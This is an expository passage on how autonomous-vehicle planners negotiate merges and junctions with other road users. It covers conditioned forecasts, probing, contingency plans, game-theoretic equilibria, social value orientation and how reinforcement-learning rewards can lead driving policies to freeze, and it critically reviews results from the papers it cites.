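The reward model in the Berkeley work has only a few features. Recent planners replace it with neural networks that make a separate prediction, for each path the self-driving car might take, of how everyone in the scene will move.

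Two research groups did this in 2026 with SMART, a network trained on recorded traffic. It forecasts traffic in short steps, selecting each road user's next small piece of motion based on everything generated so far. To condition the forecast, the planner replaces the network's selection for the ego vehicle at each step with the next piece of the plan being tested. The other vehicles in the forecast then respond to where that plan would put the ego vehicle.

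The planner in *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) selects five different manoeuvres from the map, such as an early and a late lane change, and makes only one forecast of other drivers' responses for each. It then refines each manoeuvre against its forecast, with a penalty for moving far from the original path, and carries out the best. This assumes that drivers react to what the self-driving car is evidently trying to do, so small changes to its path shouldn't alter their response. The published timings still add up to about a quarter of a second per plan, most of it spent on the forecasts.

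Distelzweig and colleagues tested the effect of conditioning by running the same planner with different forecasts. In 30 simulated lane changes in light to heavy traffic, the planner scored 89.1 out of 100 with forecasts conditioned on the car's plan and 4.4 points less with SMART forecasts that ignored the plan. Neither version had an at-fault collision, so the difference came from progress. The planner scored 3.8 points below the conditioned version when it assumed that every vehicle would keep its current speed. This was slightly better than with the unconditioned network, so general knowledge of traffic was evidently not enough to help the car change lanes.

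On a broader set of difficult scenes, conditioning made no useful difference, and the unconditioned version scored 0.1 points higher. Most driving doesn't require anyone to make room, so an average over all kinds of traffic can hide the benefit.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) added probing. Its planner generates many random variations of the current plan, groups similar ones and samples several possible futures for each group. It estimates the probability of a collision in those futures, then combines the variations into a new plan, giving the most weight to those with the lowest penalty.

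If edging forward would make another driver's intention clear, the sampled futures for that plan agree more closely, which can lower its estimated risk. The planner gives no separate reward for gaining information. Each plan is also one fixed path, so the planner doesn't work out in advance what the car would do if the other driver didn't yield. It decides that only when it plans again.

The team compared this planner with four simpler ones in a simulator where the other drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. All five planners used the same prediction network and search method.

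| Planner | Lane merges completed | On-ramp merges with a collision | Left turns ending in a standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts first, then plans | 37.5% | 10% | 15% |
| Conditions only on its previous plan | 56.25% | 25% | 10% |
| Considers one likely reaction per plan | 62.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Considers several reactions with fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 30% |
| Full planner with probing | 75% | 0% | 5% |

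The planner that predicted other drivers' movements before planning its own completed the fewest lane merges. It was also the slowest on the ramp, taking 11.5 seconds compared with 8.3 for the full planner.

The samples are small. Mustafa and colleagues report 20 runs per scenario, and no collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent. The lane-merge rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, so they can't come from 20 runs each. If there were 16 runs each, a lead of 75 to 62.5 per cent would be a difference of two merges.

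### When to stop probing

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, link probing to the safety margin. Their planner describes the driver by a single number, from cooperative to aggressive, and keeps an estimate of it with a variance. From the variance it calculates what they call clarity:

clarity = 1 / (1 + variance)

Clarity is close to 0 when the planner has almost no information about the driver and reaches 1 when no uncertainty remains. The planner penalizes low clarity, which encourages the car to probe, and the penalty disappears as clarity approaches 1. The planner also requires the average safety margin across the worst 5 per cent of predicted outcomes to exceed a set minimum plus an amount proportional to the variance. The car therefore has to keep more distance when uncertainty is high, and can come closer as the planner gathers information about the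 driver. This shift from probing to acting is gradual, with no fixed threshold.

The margin is a soft constraint, so the planner can fall short of it but incurs a penalty for doing so. Wang and colleagues prove that seeking information worsens any one plan by at most a constant times the remaining uncertainty (1 − clarity), plus any error in solving the optimisation. The proof assumes the driver's character stays the same throughout the encounter.

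The study ran each of five planners through 500 simulated merges and 500 simulated junction crossings. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded and the percentage that ended in a collision.

| Planner | Merge: success | Merge: collision | Junction: success | Junction: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity-based | 94.6 | 1.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 |
| Learns drivers' behaviour by sampling plans | 92.6 | 1.4 | 91.6 | 1.6 |
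| Probes with a safety filter in mind | 91.4 | 1.6 | 90.4 | 1.6 |
| Probes with fixed safety limits (the 2018 Berkeley method) | 86.6 | 3.0 | 84.4 | 3.2 |
| Considers risk but doesn't probe | 85.6 | 3.2 | 82.6 | 3.8 |

The improvement over the Berkeley method is substantial, with 6 collisions in 500 merges instead of 15. The results differ from those of the second planner in the table by one collision in each scenario, which could easily be chance, and that planner also completed its merges faster. Wang and colleagues adapted all the rival methods to their own simulator, so a rival's result may partly reflect how well they adapted it.

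A further set of 2,880 runs compared the full planner with versions that had parts removed. A version with a fixed safety margin and no probing had the fewest collisions, at 0.5 per cent of runs, but it was also the slowest, and 12.8 per cent of its runs ended with neither success nor a collision. The full planner collided in 0.9 per cent of runs, and only 6.2 per cent ended with neither outcome. A version that ignored uncertainty altogether was the fastest, but collided in 5.6 per cent of runs.

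Each simulation contained only two vehicles, so a merging car that failed to get in front of the other could go behind it. In a full lane, another car would be following that one. The reported solver times, 0.32 seconds for merges and 0.65 seconds for junctions, are also longer than the planner's 0.1-second time step. The paper lists real-time speed as future work.

### The driver who does not yield

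The main objection to planning on other drivers' responses is that it can make a self-driving car aggressive. If the model predicts that another driver will always brake to avoid a collision, the car can pull into any gap and rely on that driver to brake. For this reason, Trautman rejected models in which everyone gives way. Mustafa and colleagues make the same point about conditioned predictions, which treat the self-driving car as the leader and may make it expect everyone else to adapt.

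Their own results support the objection. On the ramp, the three simpler planners that conditioned their forecasts on the self-driving car's plan had collisions in 15 to 25 per cent of runs, against 10 per cent for the planner that ignored the car's influence on other drivers. All of them had the same penalty for collision risk. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the three planners' collisions to overconfident forecasts that the approaching driver would yield.

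Training on recorded traffic could encourage this mistake. People often pull into a gap because the driver behind has already started to make room. A network trained on such recordings learns that drivers usually yield when a car pulls in, and may predict that pulling in will make any driver yield. The planner can then choose a manoeuvre that looks good only because of this error. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty that kept refined plans near their original manoeuvres, the car made more progress on the difficult scenes, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points there and by 6.7 in the lane changes.

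Simpler driver models have also done badly against real behaviour. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a model from an existing planner, learned by inverse reinforcement learning, against natural human driving. The model predicted the correct manoeuvre in only 40 per cent of cases. A planner can therefore perform well in a simulation where the other drivers follow its model, yet misjudge most real drivers.

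Some aggression comes from the ego vehicle's reward rather than its predictions. In the invented merge, the other driver's reward falls from 10 to 6 when the ego vehicle pulls in, but the planner ignores this loss. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) added a "selfishness factor" that sets how much the planner values the other driver's reward. They tested six settings with 21 people on a simulated road where the two cars had to swap lanes. With a suitable setting, both cars merged sooner, so valuing the other driver's reward didn't have to slow the ego vehicle down.

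Some planners try to correct these wrong predictions by modeling different kinds of driver. The Berkeley team did this only roughly, by learning a model of one general driver and then manually lowering its weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted one. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) replaces the two types with a scale of cooperativeness. During the merge, its planner estimates how cooperative each driver in the main lane is and uses the estimate to decide how to proceed. This accounts for drivers who would yield a little, but still assumes that one rule with adjustable settings describes every driver.

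Observation can also correct an overly optimistic belief. Suppose the planner in the earlier example starts with a 90 per cent estimate that the driver will yield, but the driver keeps going. With the same invented probabilities, the estimate falls to 67 per cent after half a second, 31 per cent after one second and 9 per cent after one and a half. If the planner had started at 100 per cent, no evidence could have lowered the estimate. A forecast that allows only one reaction per plan also treats that reaction as certain within each planning cycle.

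Learning how another driver will respond takes time. In 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 5 metres per second covers 7.5 metres, so a self-driving car that has already committed to a manoeuvre may be unable to stop in time.

### Keeping a way out

A contingency plan deals with this by postponing the commitment. Instead of one path, the planner prepares a shared first part, s, followed by two continuations: A if the driver yields and B if they don't. It looks for the combination with the lowest expected cost,

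cost(s) + b · cost(A) + (1 − b) · cost(B)

where b is its belief that the driver will yield. The path through A must be safe if the driver yields, and the path through B must be safe if they don't. These are hard constraints, so a high value of b can't justify giving up the escape route.

A plan with two endings, one in case the other driver yields and one in case they don't, can get a car moving that would otherwise freeze. A single path has to be safe in both cases, and at a crowded merge the only such path may be to wait. With two endings, the car can edge forward now and decide later whether to merge.

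The shared part must end while the car can still stop outside the other lane. Suppose the planner needs one second to recognise a refusal and the car then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second, the car needs 1.9 metres to stop. At 5 metres per second, it needs 9.2 metres, so it would have to decide well before reaching the lane.

The worked example of a merge under RSS already has this structure, because the ego vehicle may enter only once a driver has slowed down. Its belief about how the driver will respond affects whether the merge is worth attempting, but not whether entering is safe. If the driver speeds up after the ego vehicle has entered, it no longer has an escape route, and safety depends on the distance the planner kept in reserve.

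Contingency planning alone doesn't account for the possibility that edging forward may persuade another driver to yield. Mustafa and colleagues consider contingency planners that use fixed forecasts too cautious, because b is the same whether the ego vehicle approaches or hangs back. A planner can combine contingency planning with this influence on other drivers by letting b depend on the shared part of the plan, while still requiring a safe continuation if the other driver doesn't yield.

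Another way to keep an escape route is to put a separate safety filter behind the planner, as in the simplex architecture that Hasuo describes for RSS. The filter can prevent a collision only if it intervenes while the car still has room to stop. One of the planners that Wang and colleagues tested takes such a filter into account while it probes, so it can avoid moves that would make the filter intervene. It had collisions in 1.6 per cent of merges, about half the rate of the Berkeley method, though the two planners also differ in other ways.

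## Who goes first as a game

A contingency plan keeps the ego vehicle safe if the other driver doesn't yield, but it doesn't determine who goes first. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models the two drivers as players.

### Two cars and one gap

Suppose two cars reach a spot that only one can pass at a time, and each must choose to go or wait without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs, with the first car's listed first.

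| | Second car waits | Second car goes |
|---|---|---|
| First car waits | −1, −1 | 0, 2 |
| First car goes | 2, 0 | −100, −100 |

Game theorists call this the game of chicken, after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. When the first car goes and the second waits, switching to waiting would lower the first car's payoff from 2 to −1, and switching to going would lower the second's from 0 to −100. This outcome is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the one with the roles swapped. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either car could raise its payoff from −1 to 2 by going if it knew the other would keep waiting.

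There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each car chooses at random. If the other car goes with probability p, the average payoffs are

going: 2(1 − p) − 100p = 2 − 102p

waiting: 0·p − 1·(1 − p) = p − 1

These are equal when p = 3/103, or about 2.9 per cent, and neither car can then do better by changing its own probability. Both cars wait in (100/103)², or about 94 per cent, of rounds. The average payoff is −0.97 each, which is worse than the 0 that a car gets by yielding to one that goes. Both cars, even the one that had to wait, would therefore do better if they agreed on who goes first.

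If the cars repeat the round until at least one goes, the standoff lasts 17 rounds on average and has a 1.5 per cent chance of ending in a crash. Raising the penalty for a crash from 100 to 1,000 lowers each car's probability of going to 3/1,003. The chance of a crash falls to 0.15 per cent, but the standoff lasts about 167 rounds on average. With one-second rounds, the average wait would grow from 17 seconds to almost three minutes.

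Repeating a one-round equilibrium is a simplification because it treats every round as the last, whereas a driver who expects a long wait has more reason to go now. If the players account for later rounds, each goes with a probability of about 10 per cent, and the standoff lasts 5 rounds with a 5.5 per cent chance of a crash. Raising the crash penalty to 1,000 then lengthens the standoff to 16 rounds and cuts the chance of a crash to 1.6 per cent, so the trade-off between delay and safety is weaker but still there. Real drivers also watch each other between rounds and can stop halfway through a move, neither of which is in the table.

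### Expecting the same outcome

The payoffs in chicken don't favour either car going first, but to drive safely, both cars must expect the same order. They crash if each expects to go first, and both wait if each expects to go second. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (2025) notes that players who settle on different equilibria risk inefficiency and even accidents.

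A planner that computes one equilibrium and carries out its own part assumes that the other driver has chosen the same one. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a self-driving car approaching a parent and child who want to cross the road. In the best equilibrium for the car, it keeps its speed while they wait. If they cross anyway, the payoffs fall to −50 for the car and −100 for the family, so even a small chance of this makes the plan unattractive. Slowing down while the family waits would reduce the car's payoff only slightly and protect both sides, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium, because if the family is certain to wait, the car gets a higher payoff by keeping its speed.

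### Fixing the order of play

One way to select an equilibrium is to decide who chooses first, as in the leader–follower game that Sadigh and colleagues used. In a game of chicken, this means the leader goes and the follower waits.

The follower could try to reverse this by threatening to go whatever the leader does. If the leader believed the threat, it would wait, and neither would gain by changing its choice. But once the leader is in the junction, the follower could carry out the threat only by crashing. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes a similar case at a car park whose entrance is too narrow for two cars. Drivers could keep to an agreed order because everyone would stop driving forever if anyone broke it. This is a Nash equilibrium even though nobody would want to carry out the threat. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, rules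 out such threats by requiring every choice to be the best one when the player makes it. In leader–follower chicken, only the outcome in which the leader goes meets this standard.

The two cars still have to agree on who leads. If both planners assume that they lead, both cars go, and if both assume that they follow, both wait. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, consider a leader–follower game suitable for a four-way stop, where the first to arrive leads, but point out that in many other situations it is unclear who should lead. They therefore use a simultaneous game, in which each driver's best plan depends on the other's. They compare the back-and-forth of adjusting these plans, until neither driver would change theirs, to tacit negotiation. Going through it step by step could take too long, so their planner solves for all the plans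 together in a single optimisation. The ego vehicle's computer simulates both sides of this negotiation, and the real driver of the other car takes no part in it.

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, makes a similar division. It finds simultaneous games suitable for merges, roundabouts and turns across oncoming traffic, where drivers keep responding to each other. Leader–follower games are found suitable where one side clearly commits first.

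In a turn-taking game, vehicles choose one after another, each knowing the choices made before its own. Pruekprasert and colleagues take the order from the traffic priority rules, so those rules determine the equilibrium. Their planner also allows for drivers who break the rules. When another car doesn't accelerate as predicted, the planner solves the game again for every possible order, 24 of them for four cars, and looks for the one that best explains what the cars just did. If the new order would let the ego vehicle accelerate harder than the old one, the planner adopts it with a probability of only 0.25, because a car that has just behaved unexpectedly may do so again.

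The order also affects how long everyone waits. In *Who Plays First?*, Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024) search for the order with the best combined outcome for all the vehicles. The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 for three vehicles to 40,320 for eight, so their method rules out whole groups of orders without testing each one. A central controller then broadcasts the chosen order. This suits aircraft under air traffic control or a fleet of delivery vehicles, but human drivers wouldn't receive the broadcast.

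### Leaving the order open

All of these games fix who chooses first, or which equilibrium to follow, before the cars have had much chance to respond to each other. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* that this fails when the other car was designed to expect a different order, or when it runs identical software and takes the same role. Their planner keeps both orders available and chooses between them based on how the other car moves.

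The planner gives the ego vehicle an "opinion", z₁, which is positive for going first and negative for going second. It estimates the other car's opinion, z₂, from how fast that car is moving. In simplified form, the ego vehicle's opinion changes at the rate

−d·z₁ + ρ·tanh(κ(z₁ − z₂))

The first term pulls the opinion back towards neutral. The second pushes it away from the other car's opinion, with a strength set by ρ, and tanh levels off, which limits the push. When ρ is greater than d/2κ, even a small difference between the opinions grows until one car is set on going first and the other on going second. If the opinions are exactly equal, the second term is zero and no difference develops. This method therefore needs an existing difference to amplify, which there always is on a real road, whereas random tie-breaking can create one between identical cars.

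In simulation, the ego vehicle merged safely in all 100 trials against cars that held a fixed speed, and in all 100 against cars that used the same method with a random preference for one role. The simulation made merging easier because the cars could change speed instantly and there were only two of them, so the ego vehicle could always go behind the other car. The method's guarantee also covers only drivers willing to accept one of the two orders.

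### A planner for gaps shorter than the car

A self-driving car merging into a full lane may have to get another driver to open a gap. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (Isele, 2019) presents a planner designed for merges where the gaps are shorter than the car.

Isele's planner searches a game tree. The root is the current traffic situation, each combination of the cars' actions is a branch, and the planner works back from the ends of the branches to find the best first move. The tree's size makes this difficult. If eleven cars each have two possible actions, there are 2,048 combinations at every step and 8.6 billion possible sequences after three steps. A merge takes several seconds, so a planner that acts ten times a second would need to look dozens of steps ahead.

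Isele reduces the tree with four approximations:

1. The planner considers intentions that last two seconds, such as "brake" or "keep going", instead of separate control commands. It replans every second.
2. It chooses which gap to aim for in a separate, coarse search that needs no simulation of the traffic.
3. It assumes that only the driver behind the chosen gap will react to the ego vehicle.
4. It simulates only one round of intentions with that driver, comparing four of the ego vehicle's with two of the driver's (braking and holding speed).

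The coarse search estimates the chance of success for each gap from its length, its distance and how willing to yield the driver behind it seems. It also accounts for what the car could do if an attempt failed. Suppose a large gap further back offers a 60 per cent chance and a nearer one offers 50 per cent, but the nearer gap will have passed by the time the large one arrives. A planner that looks only one attempt ahead picks the large gap, while one that looks two attempts ahead tries the nearer gap first and keeps the large one as a fallback, which raises the overall chance to 80 per cent.

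The estimate of a driver's willingness to yield, w, starts at 0.5. After each move, the planner updates it to

αw + (1 − α)o

where o is 1 if the driver appears to be yielding and 0 if not, and α sets how slowly the estimate changes. This is a running average, simpler than the Bayesian update of a belief.

The one-round comparison resembles the chicken table, except that the planner discards any intention that would cause a collision if the driver kept going, however unlikely the driver is to do so. The ego vehicle can move towards the lane to give the driver a chance to brake, but only while it can still slow down and return. This removes the −100 outcome for the reactions the planner has considered, but Isele cautions that a reaction it hasn't predicted may still be dangerous.

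To test the planner, Isele needed simulated drivers who respond to it. Each follows an ordinary car-following model until the ego vehicle draws level with the gap in front of that driver. As the ego vehicle then moves sideways, the driver starts to react at one random threshold and yields at another. Between the two thresholds, the driver speeds up to close the gap, which looks like someone refusing at first and then giving in.

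The ego vehicle and the other cars were 4.8 metres long. The table gives the average time to merge.

| Average gap | Looks one attempt ahead | Looks two attempts ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m | 15.2 s | 14.4 s |
| 4.8 m | 11.2 s | 10.9 s |
| 9.6 m | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |

Looking two attempts ahead helped most in the densest traffic, and adding a third made no further difference. Isele suggests that too much is unknown for longer plans to help. The whole calculation took about a tenth of a second. Simulating every gap in detail instead of choosing one first would have taken 0.8 seconds for one round and about a minute for two.

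The merge times show that a car can get into a lane with gaps half its length if the drivers there respond to it. They are weaker evidence about real traffic, because every simulated driver has a point at which they yield. The published results compare only versions of the same planner and don't include collision rates. Isele expects real drivers to vary more, and expects sensing errors and control delays that would require more caution.

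### Letting the most aggressive driver go first

*GamePlan* (Chandra and Manocha, 2021) orders vehicles by how aggressively they are driven. Its algorithm scores each nearby vehicle on behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and weaving, observed over five seconds. The vehicles then go in descending order of score. In the game of chicken, this selects the equilibrium in which the driver less likely to yield goes first.

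An obvious objection is that such a system rewards aggression. Chandra and Manocha reply with a proof based on auctions. Each driver "bids" for an early turn with their aggressiveness, and an early turn brings a time reward but also a risk, which serves as the price. A driver whose true score is v and who drives as if it were b changes their payoff by

(v − b)(1/t₁ − 1/t₂)

where t₁ and t₂ are the times at which the earlier and later turns end. Exaggerating means that b is greater than v, so the result is negative. Suppose a driver with a score of 3 imitates one with a score of 5 to finish after 4 seconds instead of 8. The time reward rises by 3 × 1/8, or 0.375, but the risk costs 5 × 1/8, or 0.625.

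The proof depends on drivers facing a real penalty for going early. In the kind of advertising auction that GAMEPLAN adapts, the winner pays money. At a junction, the only penalty is the danger of going early, and GAMEPLAN reduces that danger by having everyone else wait. A driver who learns that a self-driving car gives way to aggressive driving can therefore take an earlier turn at little risk. The software also can't tell a naturally impatient driver from a patient one who has driven aggressively for five seconds.

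In simulations of a junction without signals, GAMEPLAN had collisions in 0.1 per cent of runs with four vehicles and 0.6 per cent with ten, and deadlocks in 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. When half the drivers were aggressive, its collision rate was 0.8 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent for a first-come, first-served rule. The large difference is unsurprising, because aggressive drivers jump queues but have no reason to break an order that puts them first. The comparisons with other research groups' planners are less reliable. For one planner, the reported results with ten vehicles are 20 per cent collisions, 20 per cent deadlocks and 80 per cent successes, which add up to 120 per cent.

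Chandra and Manocha also tried the idea at a driveway with three human drivers and no self-driving car. With the ordering, a cautious driver let an aggressive one pass. Without it, the aggressive driver and a third, neutral one both stopped, and 8 seconds passed before the aggressive driver moved. The second encounter illustrates a standoff well, but the test can't show that the ordering prevented one, because each condition was tried only once and with a different pair of drivers.

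### Estimating how selfish a driver is

Schwarting and colleagues estimate how much each driver cares about the others. They use a measure from psychology called social value orientation, an angle φ that sets the weights in a person's overall payoff:

overall payoff = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other person's reward

At 0 degrees, people consider only their own reward, and at 90 degrees, only the other person's. At 45 degrees, which psychologists call prosocial, they weigh both rewards equally. At −45 degrees, they are competitive and want a larger reward than the other person gets.

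Consideration for others doesn't solve the selection problem. Two prosocial drivers in the game of chicken don't mind who goes first, because their rewards add up to 2 either way. They do mind a crash more, because each counts the other's loss as well as their own. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes with a probability of 2/103 instead of 3/103, and the average standoff grows from 17 rounds to 26. Polite drivers who keep waving each other on are in a similar position. The angle helps when a planner can use it to predict which driver will yield.

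To estimate the angle, the planner predicts how the driver would move at each of many candidate values and finds the ones that best match what the driver just did. It then uses those angles to compute a Nash equilibrium for all the cars, carries out the first step of the ego vehicle's part and starts again. Engineers can set the ego vehicle's own angle to suit the situation, for example to make it more competitive in a merge.

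Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges onto US Highway 101. Compared with a model that treated other cars as moving obstacles that kept to their lanes, a game between purely selfish drivers reduced the squared position error by 5 per cent. Giving each driver a fixed angle reduced it by 18 per cent. Re-estimating the angle throughout the merge reduced it by 25 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the angle rather than the game. Measured as a distance, the error fell by about 13 per cent.

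In one recorded merge, the driver behind the gap appeared selfish at 2 seconds, prosocial at 5 seconds when they dropped back, and selfish again after the other car had merged. A character trait wouldn't change that quickly, so the angle is better understood as a description of the driver's current behavior. Schwarting and colleagues also found that the estimate becomes reliable only when the cars affect each other. Before that, it is close to a guess, which is another reason to probe.

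The recordings also showed that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. A self-driving car that is always considerate would therefore merge differently from most people.

### Faster solutions since 2025

Game-based planners used to be too slow to use in a moving car. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) avoided computing a Nash equilibrium for this reason. Several recent methods are much faster.

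In *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) measure how much each of two drivers could gain by changing only their own plan, and add the two gains. The total is zero at an equilibrium, so their planner searches for the pair of plans with the lowest total. It checks only a random sample of alternatives, so a total of zero shows only that none of the sampled plans was better.

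Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, account for uncertainty about other drivers' intentions. They treat each possible intention of each driver as a separate player and look for plans that are best on average. They show that a single optimisation can solve the whole game. They also divide the work among parallel processes, which made the planner fast enough for real-time use in their tests. The method assumes that all drivers share the same estimate of everyone's intentions.

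| Method | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Naidja and colleagues | 0.02–0.05 s | One plan, two cars |
| *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* | 1–3 s | A whole junction encounter of about 5 s |
| *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* | 1.9 s for two vehicles, 10.4 s for four | A whole simulated interaction |

The search-based planner in the table dates from 2025, and two older methods needed 46 and 178 seconds for the same encounter. The differential games, from 2026, are meant for simulating traffic rather than steering a car, but they show how quickly the computation grows with each added vehicle. Many planners therefore consider only two vehicles at a time. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) has the merging car play only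 against its neighbours in the queue. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (Liu and Liu, 2026) instead saves time by spreading the calculation over successive planning steps.

A planner can compute an equilibrium in 50 milliseconds and still not know which one the other driver has in mind. Naidja and colleagues tested a self-driving Renault Zoé against a human driver on a test track, at a junction without signals where both cars were turning left. In one run, the Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second and let the human clear the junction first. In the other, it went first while the human was still far away. The Zoé handled both runs well, but the two cars didn't have an equal claim to go first in either.

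### A car known always to yield

Both sides will expect the same outcome if one of them always yields. Against a car that is certain to wait, the payoff is 2 for going and −1 for waiting, so everyone else goes. Millard-Ball (2018) argues in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* that this will happen to self-driving cars. Because the cars avoid risk, pedestrians "will be able to behave with impunity", and the cars may become slow enough in cities to discourage people from using them.

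With the payoffs from the game of chicken, a pedestrian does better by stepping out than by waiting if the chance that the car keeps going is below 3/103. Those payoffs count a collision as −100, but for a pedestrian it is far worse. If it counts as −100,000, the chance has to be below about 3 in 100,000. The chance that a human driver keeps going may well be higher than that, since some are drunk or looking at a phone, so most pedestrians wait. If the car reliably brakes, the chance is close to zero.

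In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an article for urban planners, Millard-Ball extends the argument to traffic between cars. Self-driving cars might cut in front of each other because each can count on the other to brake, which would make congestion worse.

This is a model, not an observation, and Millard-Ball told an interviewer that it is "certainly not a prediction", according to HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* It also depends on people recognising a driverless car. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that people who can't tell driverless cars from human-driven ones may keep waiting while both share the road.

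Experiments partly support the argument. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, participants delivered pizzas in a virtual city and could save time by crossing illegally. They did so more often in front of automated cars, largely because the risk of being hit was lower rather than because the cars were automated, as the model would predict. But rules and enforcement reduced illegal crossing in front of both kinds of car, so people weren't weighing only time against danger. People are also probably bolder in virtual traffic than they would be on a street, because it can't injure them.

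Yielding once delays the ego vehicle only slightly, but the delays add up when it meets one driver after another, as at the end of a merging lane. Each new driver can expect it to wait, and if they all go, it stays stuck even though every encounter ended in an equilibrium. In theory, the car could discourage this by sometimes refusing to yield. It must never carry out that threat against a pedestrian, because it has to brake for anyone it can avoid hitting.

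Millard-Ball suggests that cities could protect traffic speeds with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or give more streets to pedestrians. Enforcement would do little for a car stuck at a merge, because the drivers who refuse to let it in usually have the right of way.

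## Learning to negotiate by reinforcement learning

The planners described so far contain a model of how other drivers choose, which engineers either wrote by hand or fitted to recordings. Reinforcement learning lets engineers leave that model out of the planner. A computer drives a simulated car many thousands of times and learns from the results which actions work well.

Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action, which in the studies below is a neural network. At each step, the network receives data such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars and outputs an action, such as braking or moving sideways. The simulator then calculates what happens next and returns a reward, a number whose formula the engineers chose in advance. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to a high total reward become more likely. If nosing into a gap makes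 simulated drivers slow down, and merging earns a reward, the policy will come to do it more often without anyone programming it to. But the algorithm adjusts the network using only the reward, and some reward formulas lead to policies that keep the car standing still.

### How a reward can teach freezing

Take a policy that earns 1 for a merge and loses 0.01 for every second it waits, for up to 60 seconds. Each attempt to merge has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in a crash, which costs C, and otherwise succeeds. The average scores are

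merging at once: 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × C

never merging: −0.01 × 60 = −0.6

They are equal when C is 1,599. With a crash penalty above about 1,600, the best-scoring policy is to sit at the end of the lane until time runs out. Freezing is then the best answer to the problem the engineers set, not a failure of the algorithm. The penalty is not absurdly high, since it treats one crash as about as bad as 1,600 merges are good, and most people would give up far more merges than that to avoid a serious injury.

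The threshold depends on what else the car can do. Suppose it can also merge more carefully, crashing in 0.01 per cent of attempts but running out of time in 20 per cent. This scores best for any crash penalty between about 355 and 12,800. Below that range the policy learns to merge the riskier way, and above it learns to freeze.

An untrained policy drives badly, so early in training a much smaller crash penalty is enough to make never merging score better than trying. If one attempt in five ends in a crash, any penalty above 7 is enough. A policy that stops trying at this stage gets no practice, so it may never learn to merge safely.

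In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) found that a policy trained in dense traffic from the start learned to stay still in the merging lane. The reward was 1 for getting 50 metres past the merge point and −1 for a crash. Waiting had no direct penalty, although a later success was worth less. Standing still therefore scored 0, which is better than any attempt more likely to end in a crash than a merge. They solved the problem with a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty, starting in traffic that was sometimes sparse.

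Another solution is to penalize the car for standing still. In *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021) gave a car on a simulated narrow street a penalty of 3 for running out of time. The penalty for a collision was equal to the car's speed in metres per second, with a minimum of 3. Getting stuck was therefore as bad as a collision at walking pace, and less than half as bad as one at the car's target speed of 8 metres per second. This reward discourages freezing, but it is hard to defend as a measure of how bad a crash is.

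### Rare crashes make learning unreliable

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued that setting a very large crash penalty and training for longer can't work for events as rare as serious accidents. They proposed RSS a year later.

Let p be the probability that a drive ends in an accident and r the penalty for one, and let every other drive score between −1 and 1. Accidents lower the average score by p·r. If p·r is much smaller than 1, the algorithm may accept the accidents in return for slightly more successful manoeuvres, so r has to be much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the score, which measures how widely individual drives scatter around the average, is then

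Var(R) ≥ p·r² − (p·r + 1 − p)² ≈ p·r²

The first term is what accidents contribute to the average squared score, and the second is the largest possible squared average. With the paper's example of p = 10⁻⁹, r must be well above a billion. Even if r is exactly a billion, the variance is about a billion and the standard deviation about 32,000, for a score that normally lies between −1 and 1. The algorithm would also have to simulate a billion drives, on average, to encounter one accident.

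The merging example shows how this can lead to freezing. With a crash penalty of 1,000, merging scores about 0 on average and never merging scores −0.6, so the policy should merge. But in 1,000 practice attempts, there is a 26 per cent chance of two or more crashes, which would lower the measured average to −1 or less and make waiting look better. There is also a 37 per cent chance of no crashes, which would make merging look risk-free. With the same reward, the policy can therefore learn to merge cautiously, merge recklessly or freeze, depending on how many crashes happen by chance.

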